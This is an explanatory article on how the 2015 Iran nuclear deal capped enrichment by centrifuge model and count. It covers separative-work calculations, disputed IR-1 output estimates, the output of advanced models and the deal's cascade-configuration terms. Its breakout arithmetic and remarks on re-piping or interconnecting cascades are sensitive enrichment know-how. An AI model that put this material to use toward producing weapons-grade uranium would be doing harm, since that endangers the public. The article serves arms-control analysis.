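# How the 2015 Iran nuclear deal counted centrifuges, by model and by separative capacity

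## Centrifuges, enrichment and the 2015 deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and wide-ranging inspections, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. Many of the limits concerned uranium enrichment, which makes fuel for power reactors and, taken further, the explosive material of a nuclear weapon. For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium at its main plant, near Natanz, with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of a single model, the IR-1.

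### Enrichment, centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is almost entirely the isotope uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the slightly lighter form of the element that can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, typically 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Above 20 percent it counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce all of these grades, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2021), an explainer on the models Iran has built. A country that enriches uranium for fuel therefore already has the equipment to make bomb material, which is why outsiders care how many centrifuges it has.

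The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by weight. Operators convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed, and feed the gas into a rotor, a thin-walled cylinder that spins at very high speed inside a casing. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted. A longer or faster rotor separates more but is also closer to breaking apart, so improvements in centrifuges have depended largely on strong, light materials and precise manufacturing.

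A single centrifuge handles little gas and changes its concentration of uranium-235 only slightly. Operators therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade, in which machines running in parallel form a stage and each stage enriches the output of the one before. The depleted gas flows back to earlier stages, and the tails, which leave at the bottom of the cascade, have a lower concentration of uranium-235 than the uranium fed into the plant. Iran built its IR-1 cascades from 164 or 174 machines each.

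Kilograms of product are a poor measure of what a cascade can do, because a kilogram at 90 percent takes far more effort than a kilogram at 4 percent. The industry uses the separative work unit (SWU) instead. It expresses the effort of sorting a given amount of uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part, and it depends on how much material goes in and comes out and on how rich each portion is. The separative capacity of a machine or a plant is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. A hall of many weak centrifuges and a small room of strong ones can have the same capacity. (A SWU normally refers to a kilogram of uranium. Some published figures refer to a kilogram of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about a third less uranium, and those figures look correspondingly larger.)

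Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Natural uranium contains roughly 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 24 at 4 percent enrichment, four at 20 percent, and about one-ninth at 90 percent. A plant that has made reactor fuel has therefore already removed most of the uranium-238 it would need to remove to reach weapons grade. Lewis notes in *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal* that uranium at 20 percent needs relatively little further work to reach that level.

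### Iran's models, from the IR-1 to the IR-8

Iran began its centrifuge program in the late 1980s with foreign designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen centrifuge designs in the 1970s from Urenco, a British-German-Dutch enrichment company, and his network later passed designs and components to several countries, including Iran. The IR-1, which has an aluminium rotor, is based on one of those designs. Iran first tested it successfully in the late 1990s and began enriching with a full cascade of IR-1s at Natanz in 2006. The IR-1 is the oldest and weakest of Iran's production centrifuges, and for years it did nearly all of the country's enrichment.

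The IR-2m and the IR-4 are based on the P-2, a later Pakistani machine for which Khan supplied drawings and parts. Iranian engineers changed the design and used carbon fibre in the rotor assembly, and Iran has tested both models since 2009. The IR-6 has a wider rotor. Iran reportedly first built one in 2009, and by February 2013 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, had confirmed that IR-6 machines were running at the Natanz pilot plant. The IR-8 is taller and wider still. Iran told the IAEA in December 2013 that it meant to install one, and soon afterwards installed an empty casing, possibly so that the model would count as part of the programme under the previous month's interim agreement. Another model, the IR-5, has played little part.

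All the models after the IR-1 are called advanced centrifuges, and each has several times the IR-1's output. Iran has claimed that each new generation doubles the power of the last, but Iran Watch cautions that the newer machines had not run long enough for anyone to assess their output reliably.

### The programme in mid-2015

When the negotiators met for the final round, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed at two production sites, the large plant at Natanz and a smaller one at Fordow, underground near Qom. About 10,000 of the machines were enriching. The detailed counts come from the IAEA's February report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015), and from *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2015), in which Albright, Kelleher-Vergantini and colleagues reviewed the agency's next report, from May, and found the numbers at the large plant unchanged.

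| Site | Installed | Enriching | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant | 16,428 | 9,156 | 15,420 IR-1 and 1,008 IR-2m |
| Fordow | 2,710 | 696 | IR-1 only |
| Natanz pilot plant, production cascades | 328 | 328 | IR-1 only |
| Natanz pilot plant, test area | 389 | product not kept | chiefly IR-2m and IR-4, with a few IR-1, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 |

The usual figure of 19,000 covers the first two rows, which add to 19,138. (Lewis prints a total of 19,113, slightly less than the sum of the counts given for the two plants.) Adding the pilot plant brings the number to nearly 20,000.

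Many installed centrifuges were not enriching uranium because, under the interim agreement of November 2013, Iran had stopped installing centrifuges and promised not to feed uranium into any machine that had not already received it. The promise left 36 complete IR-1 cascades idle at Natanz and 12 at Fordow. It also covered the 1,008 IR-2m machines, which filled six cascades and had never enriched uranium. They made up about a twentieth of the installed centrifuges but a much larger share of the enrichment capacity Iran would have had with every machine running. Iran had also finished the preparatory work for twelve more IR-2m cascades.

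In the test area, technicians measured the enriched gas and then mixed it back with the tails, so no enriched uranium accumulated. Albright and colleagues note that, as a result, the IAEA could not tell from the material how well the advanced machines performed.

The size of the cut Iran accepted depends on which machines are counted. Under the deal, Iran would keep 6,104 installed IR-1 centrifuges, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium. *Uranium*, a chapter in the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, describes this as a reduction of about two-thirds from the number previously installed, or about one-third from the number previously operating. If only machines enriching uranium are counted both before and after, the cut is half.

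### Breakout time and the companion limits

The limit on centrifuges was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which is how long Iran would need, starting from its declared programme, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The amount counted as enough for one bomb is the IAEA's "significant quantity", 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 28 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent. In mid-2015 breakout time was estimated at two to three months, assuming Iran used every installed centrifuge and its whole stock of low-enriched uranium. The United States and its partners wanted at least a year.

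Breakout time measures only how long Iran would need to produce the material for a bomb. Turning that material into a weapon would take more time, and Iran has always denied wanting one. The measure also excludes production at secret plants, which analysts call "sneakout". Lewis reports that many experts found the breakout scenario artificial, since a government would be unlikely to start a crisis by racing to build a single bomb while inspectors watched. Breakout time still became the benchmark because it turned a dispute over acceptable risk into something both sides could calculate.

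The calculation has two main inputs, separative capacity and the uranium from which the race begins. A large stock of low-enriched uranium already contains most of the work, and in May 2015 Iran held 8,714 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride. A ceiling on centrifuges alone would therefore have achieved little. The text of the deal, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) (E3/EU+3 is the diplomatic name for the six powers and the EU), contains three companion limits, each for 15 years:

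- Iran would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms.
- It would enrich no uranium beyond 3.67 percent.
- It would do no enrichment at Fordow and keep no nuclear material there, although 1,044 IR-1s would stay in place, some idle and some converted to separate isotopes of other elements.

With the stock and its grade fixed, separative capacity was what remained to bargain over, and in 2015 that meant centrifuges.

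### From the interim deal to the return of sanctions

- **24 November 2013:** Iran and the six powers agree the Joint Plan of Action, the interim deal. It takes effect on 20 January 2014 and the parties extend it twice.
- **14 July 2015:** The parties conclude the JCPOA. Six days later the UN Security Council endorses it in Resolution 2231.
- **16 January 2016:** Implementation Day. The IAEA confirms that Iran has taken the agreed first steps, the main sanctions end, and the deal's time limits begin to run.
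- **May 2018:** President Trump withdraws the United States and reimposes American sanctions.
- **Mid-2019:** Iran begins to breach the limits.
- **June 2025:** Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign.
- **28 September 2025:** UN sanctions return, a month after France, Germany and the United Kingdom formally notify the Security Council of Iran's non-compliance.

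The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants Iran was operating, and inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). No outside body can therefore verify how many centrifuges survive or which models they are.

The legal position is in dispute. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the snapback procedure, which restores the earlier UN measures unless the Security Council votes within 30 days to keep them lifted. No such vote passed, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025) therefore lists six resolutions, passed between 2006 and 2010, as back in force. Those resolutions required Iran to suspend enrichment altogether, so on this view the permitted number of enriching centrifuges is now zero.

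Iran rejects the whole procedure. Its UN mission maintains that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025 (Sputnik Iran, *واکنش ایران به نشست شورای امنیت*, 2026, in Persian). Russia and China vetoed an extension of the sanctions-monitoring mandate on 17 September 2026, similarly arguing that all UN measures had ended under the deal (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

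Neither side of this argument still holds Iran to the deal's cap of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026), a Reuters summary that The Straits Times carried in June, describes the deal as "effectively dead", which seems fair in practice. The ten-year cap would have expired in January 2026 even if every party had complied.

### Three ways to write a ceiling

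Limiting enrichment by limiting centrifuges requires deciding what to count. If the negotiators had capped only the total number of machines, Iran could have replaced each IR-1 with an IR-8 and multiplied its capacity without exceeding the limit. Allowing only one model and capping its number prevents this, but Iran could still get more out of that model by running it better or altering it.

A cap on total separative work per year limits the quantity that determines breakout time and lets the operator choose its machines, but it is hard to verify. Inspectors can easily count centrifuges, but to verify capacity they need an agreed output figure for every installed model, including models that have barely run. For its first ten years, the deal capped the number of IR-1s, with a rule for moving towards measured output afterwards. Was a count of IR-1s the right unit, or would another have worked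 better?

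## How much separative work one centrifuge does

Comparing a limit on machines with a limit on separative work requires a figure for how much work one machine does. Centrifuges have no SWU meter, so analysts infer their output from the uranium that enters and leaves a plant. Analysts disagreed about the IR-1's output for most of the decade before the deal. Their published estimates range from 0.44 to 15 SWU a year, and much of the disagreement was more about bookkeeping than the machine.

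### The value function

The British physicist Paul Dirac introduced the measure in 1941. He gave every batch of uranium a value that depends only on its concentration of uranium-235. If x is that concentration, written as a fraction (so 3.5 percent is 0.035), the value of one kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises without limit as x approaches either 0 or 1. Well-stripped tails therefore score high, which looks odd, since nobody much wants them. But V measures how thoroughly the isotopes have come apart, whatever the use of the result. Natural uranium scores 4.87, uranium at 3.5 percent scores 3.08, and tails at 0.4 percent score 5.47.

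The separative work that a plant does is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails (W is for waste) and feed, in kilograms of uranium, and p, w and f are their concentrations of uranium-235. V has no units, so separative work is also in kilograms.

Two conservation rules tie the masses together. All the uranium that goes in comes out, so F = P + W. The same holds for the uranium-235 alone, so F·f = P·p + W·w. Combining them gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

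F/P = (p − w) / (f − w)

The concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails determine the separative work needed per kilogram of product. In *SWU for You and Me* (2009), the physicist Jeremy Bernstein considers one kilogram enriched to 95 percent, made from natural uranium with tails of 0.25 percent. It takes 211 kg of feed, leaves 210 kg of tails and requires about 231 SWU. A kilogram at 4 percent requires 5.7 SWU. Bernstein estimates that a single centrifuge would need 77 years to make the 95 percent kilogram, which implies 3 SWU a year. At the average rate of Iran's IR-1s in 2011, it would need about 300 years.

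Dirac's function is used because, in theory, it gives a centrifuge the same separative work in a year whether the machine is fed natural uranium or uranium at 20 percent. Otherwise a machine's output would vary with its feed, and a ceiling in SWU would make little sense for arms control. A single centrifuge shifts the concentration by a small step proportional to x(1 − x), so the step shrinks as either isotope becomes scarce. Suppose a machine takes in L kilograms a year at concentration x and splits them into two equal streams, at x + δ and x − δ. The gain in value is then roughly (L/2)·δ²·V″(x), where V″ is the second derivative of V. If δ = g·x(1 − x), with g a constant of the machine, x drops out of the result only if V″(x) is proportional to 1/[x²(1 − x)²], as it is for Dirac's function.

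### An estimate from plant data

The separative work of one IR-1 can be calculated, for example, from the output of the main plant at Natanz. Albright and Walrond (2011) report in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* that over the previous year the plant had used 5,860 IR-1s to produce about 150 kg a month of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent.

1. Twelve months' production is 1,800 kg of hexafluoride. Uranium makes up about 67.6 percent of that mass, or 1,217 kg.
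2. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. If the tails contain 0.4 percent, each kilogram of product takes 9.97 kg of feed and leaves 8.97 kg of tails.
3. The value balance for one kilogram of product is 3.085 + 49.084 − 48.532, or about 3.64 SWU.
4. Multiplying by 1,217 kg gives roughly 4,400 SWU a year. Dividing by 5,860 machines gives about 0.75 SWU each.

Albright and Walrond's own figure for the last quarter of the period is 0.74.

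The third step leaves a small number after two large ones have almost cancelled, and both large ones depend on the tails. The 0.4 percent was an assumption. Changing it, with the same product and the same machines, moves the answer by half:

| Assumed tails | Feed per kg of product | SWU per kg of product | Plant total, SWU a year | SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 7.0 kg | 4.81 | 5,900 | 1.0 |
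| 0.40% | 10.0 kg | 3.64 | 4,400 | 0.75 |
| 0.48% | 13.0 kg | 3.22 | 3,900 | 0.67 |

There is a case for each of the lower two rows. Iran's statements about the plant implied ten kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product, which corresponds to tails of 0.40 percent. IAEA data for the year showed thirteen kilograms, and the mass balance then puts the tails at 0.48 percent. But that balance treats everything other than product as tails, and some of the gas at Natanz went into dump tanks. Operators emptied a cascade's gas into these tanks when centrifuges broke or vibrated too much, so that it would not dilute the product. Albright and Walrond suspect that much of the excess feed ended up there. If so, the true tails were below 0.48 percent and the centrifuges did more separative work than the bottom row shows. Albright and Walrond estimate that the dump tanks held about a tenth of the total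 separative work, and adding it back would raise 0.75 to about 0.83.

The number of machines is about as uncertain. About 8,000 IR-1s were installed at the plant in 2011, and dividing by all of them gives 0.55. The IAEA had also warned that some centrifuges in the operating cascades might not be enriching. If so, the rest averaged more than 0.75. Failing to convert the mass of uranium hexafluoride to the mass of uranium would give 1.1.

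### Estimates of the IR-1 from 2003 to early 2009

Joshua Pollack collected 33 published estimates of the IR-1's separative capacity for *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk. He separated nominal figures, the most the design could deliver on paper, from actual figures, the average that working machines achieved. People confused the two in many of the early disputes.

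The first estimates appeared in early 2003, just after IAEA inspectors had seen the machine. Mark Hibbs, a reporter for the nuclear trade press, reported officials' estimates, which ranged from 6 to 15 SWU a year. According to Pollack, these figures were so high because the inspectors were used to more modern centrifuges. By September, David Albright and Corey Hinderstein had lowered the estimate to 2 SWU a year.

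Iran had published almost nothing on the IR-1's performance, so analysts next estimated it from the European designs the machine was based on. Albright's group traced it to a Urenco centrifuge called the 4M, which reportedly produced about 3 SWU a year. Hibbs traced it to other Urenco machines, including the CNOR, which also produced about 3 but had six rotor segments to the IR-1's four. Scaling down by segment count gives 2 for the IR-1. Houston Wood, using computer codes validated in the American centrifuge programme, calculated a maximum of 2.1 to 2.2 for the Pakistani machine that Iran had copied. Most experts adopted a nominal figure near that value, although Albright and colleagues kept to 3. Bernstein's *Another Dirac* (2010) puts the physical limit for this kind of centrifuge higher, at about 5 SWU a year, with actual production at best half of that.

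In April 2006 Gholamreza Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that 48,000 centrifuges could produce 30,000 kg of 3.5 percent uranium a year, using ten kilograms of feed for each kilogram of product. Jeffrey Lewis used these numbers in Arms Control Wonk's *More Fun With SWU* (2006) to calculate the output of each machine. The feed ratio gives tails of 0.40 percent and therefore 3.64 SWU per kilogram of product, so each machine would do 3.64 × 30,000 / 48,000, or about 2.3 SWU a year. This estimate was for a plant that Iran had not yet built, although it seemed to confirm the nominal figure. If Aghazadeh meant kilograms of hexafluoride, the result drops to about 1.5. Other analysts arrived at about 1.4 from Iranian statements about a single 164-machine cascade.

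Production data replaced this sort of inference once the main plant at Natanz began enriching in 2007 and IAEA reports started to record its output. In May 2008, Scott Kemp estimated an actual output of 1 SWU per centrifuge. In February 2009, Andreas Persbo calculated that the cascades were running at 27 to 36 percent of capacity, or 0.59 to 0.79 SWU per centrifuge, the first estimate of actual output below 1 SWU. According to Arms Control Wonk, the estimates fell in bursts as new information came out, and a newcomer to the debate was usually the first to lower them.

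### The dispute of 2009 and 2010

In September 2009 Western governments accused Iran of secretly building the plant at Fordow, which was to hold 3,000 IR-1s. That November, Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the plant was poorly sized for either reactor fuel or bombs. According to Barzashka's summary in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, their premise was that the IR-1s at Natanz were achieving only 0.44 SWU a year each and that this was the best guide to Fordow. On that basis, the plant would need three to four years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group in Washington, thought it would need about one year.

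Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment Plant*, gave the Institute's own average for nine months at Natanz as 0.6 to 0.7 SWU per centrifuge, but called it "undoubtedly too low" because the IAEA's machine counts included centrifuges that were idle or broken. As evidence, they noted that between June and October 2009 the number counted as enriching fell from about 4,920 to 3,936, while daily output stayed at 2.75 kg. The fifth of the machines no longer counted had presumably been producing little, unless the others had improved. For new cascades at Fordow, they thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU reasonable.

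Four days later, the same pair disputed the 0.44 figure directly in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (2009). At 0.44 SWU a year each, 3,936 machines would provide 1,732 SWU a year. With tails of 0.4 percent, that would produce 704 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a year, but Natanz was producing 996 kg a year.

Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, disputed every input to that calculation. They pointed out that 0.4 percent was the lowest enrichment inspectors had found in particles of depleted uranium, and that the average for the tails had to come from the mass balance, which gave 0.46 percent. (Using 0.46 percent raises the predicted output to about 770 kg, which closes a quarter of the gap.) More machines had been running earlier in the year than in November. The 996 kg came from Iranian logbooks, which overstated the product,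 whereas the Federation had used measurements that the IAEA had calibrated independently. The choice of record made a large difference over short periods. For August to October 2009, the logbooks gave 1.0 SWU per machine, compared with 0.49 from the calibrated data.

They also answered the point about idle machines. Using the lowest machine count for each reporting period would raise the figure only from 0.44 to 0.47, so at least half of the centrifuges listed as operating would have to be idle for the Institute's objection to matter. That seems a strong reply for 2009. The figures Albright and Walrond published two years later support it, ranging from 0.49 to 0.64 for November 2008 to October 2009.

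The Federation's forecast was less accurate. It assumed that Iran would improve only gradually, but the average at Natanz was about 0.9 from late November 2009 to early August 2010. Such an average depends on which machines are running as well as on the model, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Iran had learned to run the IR-1 better. Stuxnet, a computer worm that altered the speed of the centrifuges, had destroyed about 1,000 of them, and Iran had switched off many more. The machines still running were mostly in the older part of the plant, and one interpretation is that they had always been the better ones. When Iran brought the newer cascades back, the average fell again, to 0.74 by August 2011.

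The Institute's later figures also depend on when the centrifuges are counted. For August to October 2010, the figure is 0.99 SWU per machine using the number of centrifuges at the start of the period and 0.78 using the number at the end.

In Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), Pollack tried to resolve the disagreement by averaging the experts' estimates. He excluded the nominal figures and got a mean of 0.97 SWU, with a one-standard-deviation range of 0.53 to 1.41. The method treated the experts' errors as independent, which was doubtful because several of them were reading the same IAEA reports. He abandoned it two months later because none of the experts had stated how confident they were.

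By then the estimates had already moved closer together. In February 2010 Albright and Walrond put the average at Natanz between 0.5 and 1.0 SWU, which overlapped with Kemp's 0.6 to 0.9 and the Federation's 0.44 to 0.88. Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) described this as a truce in what Pollack called "the SWU Wars".

The two sides still disagreed about how well Iran was doing. That July the Financial Times quoted Oelrich as saying that the centrifuges were only 20 percent efficient. Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010) replied in *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?* that the true figure was 45 to 66 percent. They divided a newer output figure, 0.9 SWU, by an Iranian target of between 1.36 and 2 SWU. Efficiency is achieved output divided by design output, and people disagreed about both figures for the IR-1.

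By 2015 the working range for an IR-1 was 0.75 to 1.0 SWU per year, and the deal credited each machine with 1.0. Given the IR-1's record, that figure is slightly generous, so using it gives a cautious estimate of how fast Iran could make bomb material.

In an article for the trade journal NEI Magazine, Barzashka and Oelrich explain that the IAEA accepts separative capacity as proprietary information, which its inspectors do not directly collect. Inspectors record how much uranium enters and leaves the cascades, how enriched it is and how many machines are operating, because they need those figures to account for the material. The figures describe the whole plant, so if output is low, inspectors cannot tell from them whether the centrifuges are poor or the cascades connect them badly. Some loss is unavoidable, because gas of different enrichments mixes between stages and some of it stays in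 the equipment. Barzashka and Oelrich write that "the performance of 164 connected machines is less than 164 times" that of one. Better inspection alone would therefore not have settled the argument sooner, and the deal had to create a measuring procedure for the newer models.

### Output of the advanced models

Longer and faster rotors separate more, so output varies widely between centrifuge models. Lewis's 2006 post reproduces a table by Marvin Miller of MIT that gives 1 to 3 SWU a year for the Pakistani P-1, 5 for the P-2, 10 for a Russian machine, 40 for one of Urenco's and 300 for an American design. All of Iran's production models have low output by that standard.

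Each advanced model has at least three possible output figures: a theoretical maximum, the result for a single machine or a small test cascade, and the average in a full production cascade. The production average is the lowest, and it is the one that matters for breakout time. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), from the Institute for Science and International Security, has the fullest set of figures from around the time of the deal. The Institute got its cascade figures for the IR-2m and IR-4 from unnamed officials and Iranian statements. The IR-6 and IR-8 had never run in full cascades, so it estimated their output at 80 percent of the theoretical maximum. The table compares the Institute's figures with later ones, all in SWU a year.

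| Model | Theoretical | Single machine or small cascade | Full cascade, 2016 | Full cascade, later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2–3 (nominal estimates) | no figure | 0.9–1.0, from experience at Natanz | 0.5–1.0 (2021), about 0.8 (2025) |
| IR-2m | no figure | above 3.7 | 3.7, measured | 3.67 (2021) |
| IR-4 | no figure | above 3.8 | 3.8, measured | 3.3 (2021) |
| IR-6 | 8.1 | 6.8, measured | 6.5, projected | 5.25 (2021), 5 (2025), 5.2 (2026) |
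| IR-8 | 16.2 | not yet run on uranium | 13, projected | none |

The 2021 column comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), which kept the earlier estimate for the IR-2m and lowered those for the IR-4 and IR-6. It warns that averages in practice may be lower still, because machines break and cascades may perform worse when making highly enriched uranium. A June 2025 Iran Watch table gives 4 to 5 SWU for both the IR-2m and the IR-4. The cascade figures are a better guide, because Iran Watch bases its range on the P-2, an earlier design, and estimating from earlier designs also produced the figures of 2 or 3 SWU for the IR-1, which were too high.

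Recent production data provide a good check on the IR-6's capacity. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) estimates that two IR-6 cascades at Fordow made 69 kg of uranium at 60 percent from feed at 20 percent between 5 December 2024 and 8 February 2025. With tails of 4 percent, the value balance gives 3.5 kg of feed and 4.48 SWU for each kilogram of product. The cascades therefore did about 309 SWU in 65 days, or roughly 1,740 a year. They held 350 machines, according to Iran Watch, so each machine did 5.0 SWU a year. Iran fed in 243 kg over the period, which matches the assumed ratio almost exactly, so this figure is firmer than anything available for the IR-1 in 2009. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston, 2026) uses two different cases in the IAEA's data to get 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175 machines,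 or 5.2 each. Some analysts still round upwards. Strategic Simplicity's *Coming Up Short*, a deliberately rough model of breakout, assumes about 6.

The 2016 projection for the IR-6 was about a quarter too high. IR-6 cascades reach a little over 60 percent of their theoretical output, well short of 80 percent. If the IR-8 fell short in the same proportion, a full cascade would average about 10 SWU per machine instead of 13. This can't be checked against experience, because in late May 2025 Iran had only one IR-8 installed at its declared sites, and it was not accumulating enriched uranium.

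A national total depends on whether it counts installed or only operating centrifuges, and the gap between the two is larger when the models have higher capacity. By Albright and colleagues' estimates, Iran's installed centrifuges had a capacity of about 58,800 SWU a year in February 2025, and those actually enriching had about 45,600. The printed total for the operating machines is 43,768, but it leaves out one of the four groups listed. The difference between installed and operating capacity, roughly 13,000 SWU a year, is well over twice the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s.

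A difference in units may explain a good part of the large gap between Iranian claims for the newer models and lower Western estimates. Iran Watch lists claims from Iranian officials or media of 10 SWU for the IR-6 and 24 for the IR-8, and notes that they may be in hexafluoride units, which give figures 1.47 times higher. Dividing by 1.47 gives 6.8 and 16.3, almost exactly the Institute's measured output for the IR-6 outside full cascades and its theoretical value for the IR-8.

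## What the text of the deal counted

The deal states its central limit twice, in the main text and in *Annex I*, the technical annex on nuclear measures. Paragraph 2 of the main text limits Natanz for ten years to a "total installed uranium enrichment capacity of 5060 IR-1 centrifuges". It expresses capacity as a number of machines and gives no figure in SWU. *Annex I* gives none either.

Paragraph 27 of the annex allows Iran at most 5,060 IR-1 machines in at most 30 cascades, "in their current configurations in currently operating units" at the main Natanz plant. Without it, the "5060 IR-1 centrifuges" in paragraph 2 could be read as a unit of capacity, and Iran could have asked to fill it with another model. For example, 1,370 IR-2ms at 3.7 SWU a year each would do about as much work as 5,060 IR-1s at 1.0.

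The word "installed" also matters, because a machine in its place in a cascade counts whether it is spinning, idle or broken. The deal therefore avoids an important question in the disputes of 2009 and 2010, which was how many of the centrifuges listed as enriching were really doing so. On 16 January 2016, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran was within the limit. A limit on measured output would have been hard to certify that day, because the main plant was not enriching. Enrichment resumed a week later.

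### The terms of paragraph 27

The deal limited the number of centrifuges so that Iran couldn't add machines, and specified the model so that it couldn't replace them with more powerful ones. If every machine had been an IR-2m, the same number would have supplied about 18,700 SWU a year.

Because the deal counted centrifuges by model, both sides had to agree on what each model name meant. Otherwise Iran could have put a better rotor in an IR-1 casing and still called the machine an IR-1. Paragraph 54 therefore required an agreed template for describing eight types of centrifuge, with definitions, by Implementation Day, and Iran supplied it in time.

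The terms on cascades and configurations limit how Iran can pipe its centrifuges together. Re-piping a centrifuge does not change how much separative work it does, but it does change how much of that work ends up in useful product. A cascade laid out to make reactor fuel wastes some of that work when the operator uses it to enrich towards weapons grade. There is less material to handle as the uranium gets richer, so a plant designed for bomb material would use smaller cascades for the later steps. The ceiling of 30 cascades stops Iran from splitting its 5,060 machines into a larger number of small cascades, and the reference to current configurations stops it from changing the layout inside each one. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* bases its estimate of a one-year breakout on the existing layout, which was not optimised for highly enriched uranium. Some outside experts thought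 that Iran could cut the time by a few months or more if it re-piped the cascades and took other steps, such as reinstalling stored machines.

Joining cascades end to end is another way to reach higher enrichment with the same machines. JINSA's *Necessary Safeguards for a Final Deal with Iran* notes that Iran had done this before the interim agreement to make uranium at nearly 20 percent. JINSA, a Washington think tank, wanted inspectors to verify that the connecting tubes had been removed and were not put back. Paragraph 27 does not mention such tubes, but adding them would plainly alter the configuration. Under the interim agreement, the IAEA had already been using surveillance to confirm that two cascades at the pilot plant were not interconnected.

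Paragraphs 31 and 72 also restrict centrifuges to the sites and activities named in the deal and make Natanz the only enrichment site for 15 years, since a limit on one plant would achieve little if Iran could build another. Within the main plant, the phrase "currently operating units" limited the permitted cascades to ones that were already enriching in 2015. A unit there is a block of 18 cascades. The IAEA took "current" to mean at the time the parties agreed the deal, so Iran could not change the layout and then call the new one current. The clause does not list the 30 cascades, though, so Iran was presumably free to keep the ones that ran best.

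Iran could still raise output by running the same IR-1s better. Analysts in 2015 credited each machine with 0.75 to 1.0 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would produce about 3,800 to 5,060 SWU a year, and any output in that range complies with the count. Paragraph 55 also required an agreed procedure for measuring centrifuge performance. The Belfer Center reads this more strictly, as a way to ensure that any significant improvement in the IR-1 would put Iran over the cap. The word "capacity" in both clauses gives that reading some support. But paragraph 55 only calls for a procedure, and Annex I gives no output above which 5,060 IR-1s would exceed the cap, so it would have been difficult to bring a case against Iran.

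An inspector could check most of paragraph 27 by walking through the permitted units and confirming that they held 30 cascades of 164 or 174 machines each, with pipework that matched the layout on record. For 15 years, the agency could enter the relevant buildings daily on request. It also had an Online Enrichment Monitor on the pipes. World Nuclear News' *Implementation day for JCPOA* describes the monitor as continuously measuring the gas flowing out of the cascades to verify that enrichment stays within 3.67 percent. The monitor checked the uranium's grade, and nobody needed to estimate output to decide whether Iran had too many centrifuges.

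### Where 5,060 comes from

The odd number is the sum of 30 whole cascades. Iran originally built each cascade at Natanz with 164 centrifuges, and by November 2011 it had modified 15 of them to hold 174, according to the IAEA (2011). If a is the number of small cascades and b the number of large ones, then

a + b = 30

164a + 174b = 5,060

Thirty cascades of 164 machines would hold 4,920, which is 140 short of 5,060. Each cascade of 174 adds ten, so 14 of the 30 must be the larger size, giving (16 × 164) + (14 × 174) = 2,624 + 2,436 = 5,060. No other combination of these two sizes produces that total, whatever the number of cascades, so anyone who knew the sizes could have worked out from the total that there were 30 cascades.

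The same method works on the IAEA's February 2015 counts for the main plant if every full cascade held either 164 or 174 machines.

| IR-1 cascades | Of 164 | Of 174 | All cascades | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant, installed in 2015 | 24 | 66 | 90 | 15,420 |
| Natanz main plant, enriching in 2015 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 9,156 |
| Natanz main plant, kept under the deal | 16 | 14 | 30 | 5,060 |
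| Fordow, kept under the deal | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1,044 |

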